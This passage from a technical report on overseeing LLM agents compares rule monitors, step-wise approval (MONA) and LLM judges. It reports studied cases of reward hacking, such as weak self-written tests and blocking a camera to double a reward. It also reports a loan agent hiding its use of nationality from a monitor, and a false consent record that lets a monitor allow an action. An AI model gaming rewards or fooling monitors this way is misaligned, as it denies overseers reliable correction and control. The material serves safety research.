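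The increase in success is partly due to the definition of success, which gives an agent no credit for completing a task if it breaks a rule on the way. Agent-C prevents the violation, so an agent that would have broken a rule can now get credit by completing the task another way. The figures don't show that agents complete more tasks overall.

Agent-C usually did better than two other safeguards on the open models. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, the guard model DynaGuard reached 9.6% success, and AgentSpec, which applies rules written by a developer, reached 37.4%. On airline tasks with the same model, however, AgentSpec succeeded slightly more often than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but only 79.3% of AgentSpec's runs conformed.

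With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without any safeguard. ContrAgent's checks seem much faster, but the two papers used different tasks, models and computers, so their times aren't directly comparable.

### Following the rules and avoiding harm

Both systems mainly measure whether an agent follows written rules. An agent can break a rule without doing any harm, as the τ²-bench results for ContrAgent show. The benchmark normally scores only the final state of a customer database, and by that measure Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, depending on the field. When the researchers also required it to follow the 37 rules they could check, the figure fell to 0% in every field.

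Most of this drop came from one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of Claude 3.7's otherwise correct runs broke it. Without this rule, the figures rose to 59% for retail, 26% for airlines and 19% for telecoms, compared with 60%, 36% and 25% for the database score alone. Other violations look more serious. In telecoms, for example, o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

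Agent-C's tests include 34 extra tasks in which a user tries to get the agent to do something harmful, such as cancelling another customer's order. On the 17 retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards broke the rules in 13 and completed the harmful goal in 5 of those 13.

With Agent-C, every model had a harm rate of 0%. But the researchers counted a run as harmful only if it also broke the rules, so a system that enforces every rule scores 0% by definition, even if it causes harm that the rules allow.

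The shop's agent could cause such harm. Its rules let it identify a customer by email address alone, so they allow it to give the details of an order to anyone who knows the customer's email address and order number. The tests also added a tool that the agent calls to record the user's consent. If the agent calls it when the user hasn't agreed, the record shows a false approval and the monitor allows the action.

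## When the approver is a person or a language model

The checks described so far apply written rules to labelled events. A person or a language model can also judge what a message means, for example whether "the figures look fine, go ahead" gives away part of a confidential file. Such approvers need information about the past for the same reason a program does.

### Approving one step at a time

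Step-by-step approval can also be used to train agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action *a*ᵢ, taken in state *s*ᵢ, with every reward that follows:

> *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

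Here γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA credits the action with only two amounts:

> *r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

The agent is trained on the immediate reward and on the approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. The agent therefore gains nothing in training from a plan unless the overseer can see why the plan's steps are useful.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through several steps that would not be enough individually. In one experiment, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns a reward for each test it passes. A second model, which sees only the problem and the tests, rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct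 tests so simple that bad code could pass them. With the same ratings, the MONA agent didn't learn to do this, and its code did better on separate high-quality tests.

MONA achieved this by removing the incentive to set up the second step, without giving the rater extra information. Removing the incentive isn't enough for the running example. Reading a file and writing to a client can each be useful, so an approver who receives only the current step can approve both and thereby permit *r s*, even if the agent never planned a leak. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives nearly the same example, in which an agent reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

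However, MONA doesn't require the overseer to be memoryless. The state *s*ᵢ can include the transcript or the flag. In the LessWrong discussion *mona managed myopia with approval feedback*, a reply apparently written by co-author Rohin Shah says that overseers do see the history of the run, and recommends also showing them the action's immediate result. The approval must not depend on how the rest of the run turns out. When the researchers based approval on the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, reward hacking came back.

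A developer could also make each step larger, so that the overseer reviews the read and the send together. But larger steps are harder to evaluate, and MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step.

The approver's judgement matters too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reproduces a task in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this hack in 91.5% of runs, while agents trained using MONA with an ideal approver never did. In small pilot tests, the best learned approver also prevented the hack, but the agent trained with it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal approver.

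### Three ways to supply the past

An approver can receive the history as a full transcript, a free-text summary, or a monitor state that a program computes and displays beside the proposed action.

| | Full transcript | Free-text summary | Monitor state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who updates it | a program adds each event | a language model, perhaps the agent itself, rewrites it | a program applies the transition table |
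| What goes missing | nothing in the log, but the approver has to find the relevant events | whatever the writer leaves out | every distinction that the written rules don't make |
| How an error shows | the approver overlooks an event and leaves no sign of having done so | a missing event looks like one that never happened | the state is wrong, and someone can replay the log to find where it went wrong |

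The summary "The agent read the salary file and the user approved release" is true after both *r a* and *a r*, which require opposite verdicts on a send, and nothing in it shows that the order is missing. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its judge receives a log of evidence selected by an earlier step, with instructions that an empty log "is not proof of safety".

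A summary is riskier still if the agent writes it and is rewarded for what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that rewrites loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects each applicant using only the rewritten text. In their artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did 70% of the time. A monitor read everything the agent wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent incurred almost no penalties, yet its decisions still depended on nationality. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

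The monitor state avoids these problems for the rules it was built for, but it doesn't cover a rule that someone adds halfway through a run. A developer who also keeps the transcript can replay it through a monitor for the new rule.

### An approval screen for the running example

Suppose the agent reads a confidential contract at step 3, and the user approves release at step 5. The agent reads a salary file at step 9 and the contract again at step 12. After 27 unrelated steps, it proposes a message to a client. The user could see this screen:

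| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | send "The figures look fine, go ahead" to the client |
| Approval needed? | yes, the agent has read confidential files since your last approval |
| Files waiting | salary file (step 9), contract (step 12) |
| Your last approval | step 5 |
| If you release | both files are released, and the agent may send messages until it next reads a confidential file |
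| If you refuse | the message is not sent, and both files keep waiting |

The one-bit flag supplies only the "yes". The program must also store the file names and step numbers, because the user needs them to decide. If the screen named only the latest file, the user might agree to release the contract and unknowingly release the salary file too.

When the monitor determines that approval is needed, the user decides whether to give it. If the user chooses to release the files, the program records *a*, moves the monitor to "clean" and checks the send again. In the earlier example of 100 runs, this screen would appear for 10 sends instead of all 100. Fewer prompts may help users stay attentive, since the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

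### Experiments that give judges more of the run

The phone-agent experiment at the start of this report suggests that context helps, but other experiments show that a longer record isn't always enough.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses 248 recorded runs averaging 7.9 steps. The agent stayed within its task in 80 runs and drifted away from it at a known step in 81. In the other 87, it did plausible work without meeting the task's requirements, or carried on after finishing, which the researchers call pseudo-consistency.

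One judge evaluated runs one step at a time and three steps at a time, and a different judge evaluated the full record. All three setups had F1 scores near zero on pseudo-consistent runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that are bad) and recall (the share of bad runs that are flagged). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the full-record judge was a different system and none of the three setups was designed for this task.

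He and colleagues built their own monitor, which combines a language model with a computed state. Before the run, the model lists what the user's request requires. At each step, it fills in fixed fields, such as whether the action fits the agent's role and whether evidence supports it. An ordinary program turns these fields into scores, updates the state and decides whether to raise an alarm. With the two larger models they tested, the monitor's F1 on drift was above 93% in all three task areas, and it raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of the benign runs.

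On pseudo-consistent runs, however, F1 ranged from 0% to 98.4% across models and task areas, with a median of 18.2%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when a task is complete. Financial and clinical questions mostly involve reading, so there is often no visible sign of completion. He and colleagues argue that no monitor limited to the request and the record can reliably make up for this. A better memory wouldn't help the judge in these cases, because it never received the observation it needs.

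*Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a different failure. Gemini 3 Flash judged more than 2,000 runs with access to each run's full transcript and the grading program's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found by matching the parameters of tool calls. When it also had the server's audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The sample of 27 is small, and the program's verdicts were treated as correct. Still, the judge had both the rules and the events, so neither observation nor memory explains the misses. A computed state can help here without adding any information, because the program does the step that the judge does unreliably.

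*DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark of whole runs on which frontier models reached an F1 of only 76.7%. None of these experiments lengthens the transcript while keeping the judge and the task fixed, so they don't show how length alone affects accuracy.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* varied the number of constraints that a judge had to apply. When a second model judged each call, agents completed 68% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, 26% with three or four, and 6% with ten or more. The judge stopped at least 96% of forbidden tasks regardless of the number of constraints. With ContrAgent instead, agents completed at least 77% of permitted tasks regardless of the number of constraints.

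### Requirements that nobody has written down

People often have requirements for an agent that they never state as rules. A user who asks it to "prepare for Tuesday's meeting" doesn't list the files it may open. Other requirements, such as "don't hint at anyone's salary", depend on meaning or intent. A transition table can't test any of these directly, which is a serious objection to treating approval as a problem of observation and memory.

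One response is to divide the work between a judge and the monitor. The judge labels each file as confidential or ordinary, and each user message as an approval or something else. The monitor then records what follows from those labels. The system in He et al. also has a model write down part of the requirement before the run starts.

This works if the judge can choose the right label from what it receives. The judge has to know what the salary file says to recognise a message that paraphrases it, so it needs some memory as well. The labelling model in He and colleagues' system also receives the earlier steps, so their results don't show that a judge could label each step in isolation.

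Labels don't help if a requirement compares several runs, as the ban on using nationality does. Farquhar and colleagues found that the loan agent relied on nationality by changing the applicant's nationality in otherwise identical applications and comparing the results. Even with a perfect memory of everything in one run, an approver would still have lacked this comparison.

### How labelling errors persist

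A monitor that stores labels also stores any incorrect ones, so in the running example, each kind of error lasts until a later event corrects the flag.

| Labelling error | Effect on later sends | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| misses a confidential read | allows sends that need approval | the next read labelled confidential |
| labels an ordinary file confidential | refuses legitimate sends | the next approval |
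| misses an approval | refuses legitimate sends | the next recognised approval |
| labels an ordinary message an approval | allows sends that need approval | the next read labelled confidential |

Suppose the judge misses 5% of confidential reads, and the agent reads one confidential file and then attempts ten sends without approval. With probability 5%, the flag is never set and all ten messages go out. If the judge instead rereads the transcript before every send, with an independent 5% chance of missing the read each time, at least one message goes out with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

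The expected number of forbidden messages is 0.5 in both cases. The monitor fails in fewer runs, but when it fails, it repeats the error. A judge that misunderstands a file once will probably misunderstand it again, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller in practice.

False alarms build up over a long run. If the judge labels 2% of ordinary files confidential and the agent reads 50 of them before its first send, the probability that the flag is set is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The user can correct a false alarm because the approval screen names the file. But if the judge misses a confidential file, no screen appears and the user can't catch the error. Labeling a file confidential is therefore safer when the judge is unsure, although it leads to more prompts.

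Some rules have no event that corrects a mistake. In the Slack error that Kekatos and colleagues found, for example, one false approval stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run.

A state can also be designed so that older steps count for less. He and colleagues' state includes a running total, *S*ₜ = γ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ, where *u*ₜ measures how far step *t* departs from the task. If γ is 0.9, a labelling error made 30 steps ago counts for only about 4% of its original size, but so does a correctly labelled departure. This suits a monitor that looks for gradual drift, but the total can't replace the flag, which must last until an approval.

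### Two results on R-Judge

Two of the studies already described also tested their rules on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records (301 unsafe and 270 safe). Their results seem to conflict. Kekatos and colleagues' five generic rules caught 23.6% of the unsafe records and flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent reached an average F1 of 91.8%, using contracts drawn from the benchmark's own list of risk types.

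The studies report different metrics, but these can be converted to the same scale. The ContrAgent counts below are approximate because they are calculated from its average precision and recall.

| | Five generic rules | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records caught (recall) | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | about 262 of 301 (87.0%) |
| Safe records flagged | 44 of 270 (16.3%) | about 8 of 270 (3%) |
| Precision | 61.7% | 97.0% |
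| F1 | 34.1% | 91.8% |

The gap therefore doesn't come from the choice of metric. The ContrAgent paper gives an F1 of 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. A checker that called every record unsafe would have an F1 of 69.0%.

The difference is in the rules. ContrAgent's rules can also match patterns in what the user and the model write, while the generic rules discard the arguments of each call. Only 2 of the 571 records contain an explicit approval, so the generic rules again mostly flag types of action, and many of the unsafe records involve something else, such as bad advice or false information. Kekatos and colleagues concluded that R-Judge shows the limits of checking the structure of a run. ContrAgent's higher score shows that deterministic rules can exceed 23.6%.

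ContrAgent's developers built the contracts with access to the benchmark's list of risk types, which describes what the benchmark counts as unsafe. The 91.8% therefore doesn't show that rules can cover requirements nobody has written down, and a deployed agent may face risks that are not on any such list. Even with the list, the contracts missed about 39 unsafe records. According to the paper, whether those records are unsafe depends on meaning rather than procedure.

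Neither result measures the value of memory. The ContrAgent paper says its R-Judge results are driven by the reconfirmation rule discussed earlier, whose formula leaves out the untrusted read. Kekatos and colleagues found no user confirmations in any R-Judge record. On such records, the formula as written would flag every send, just as a memoryless rule would.
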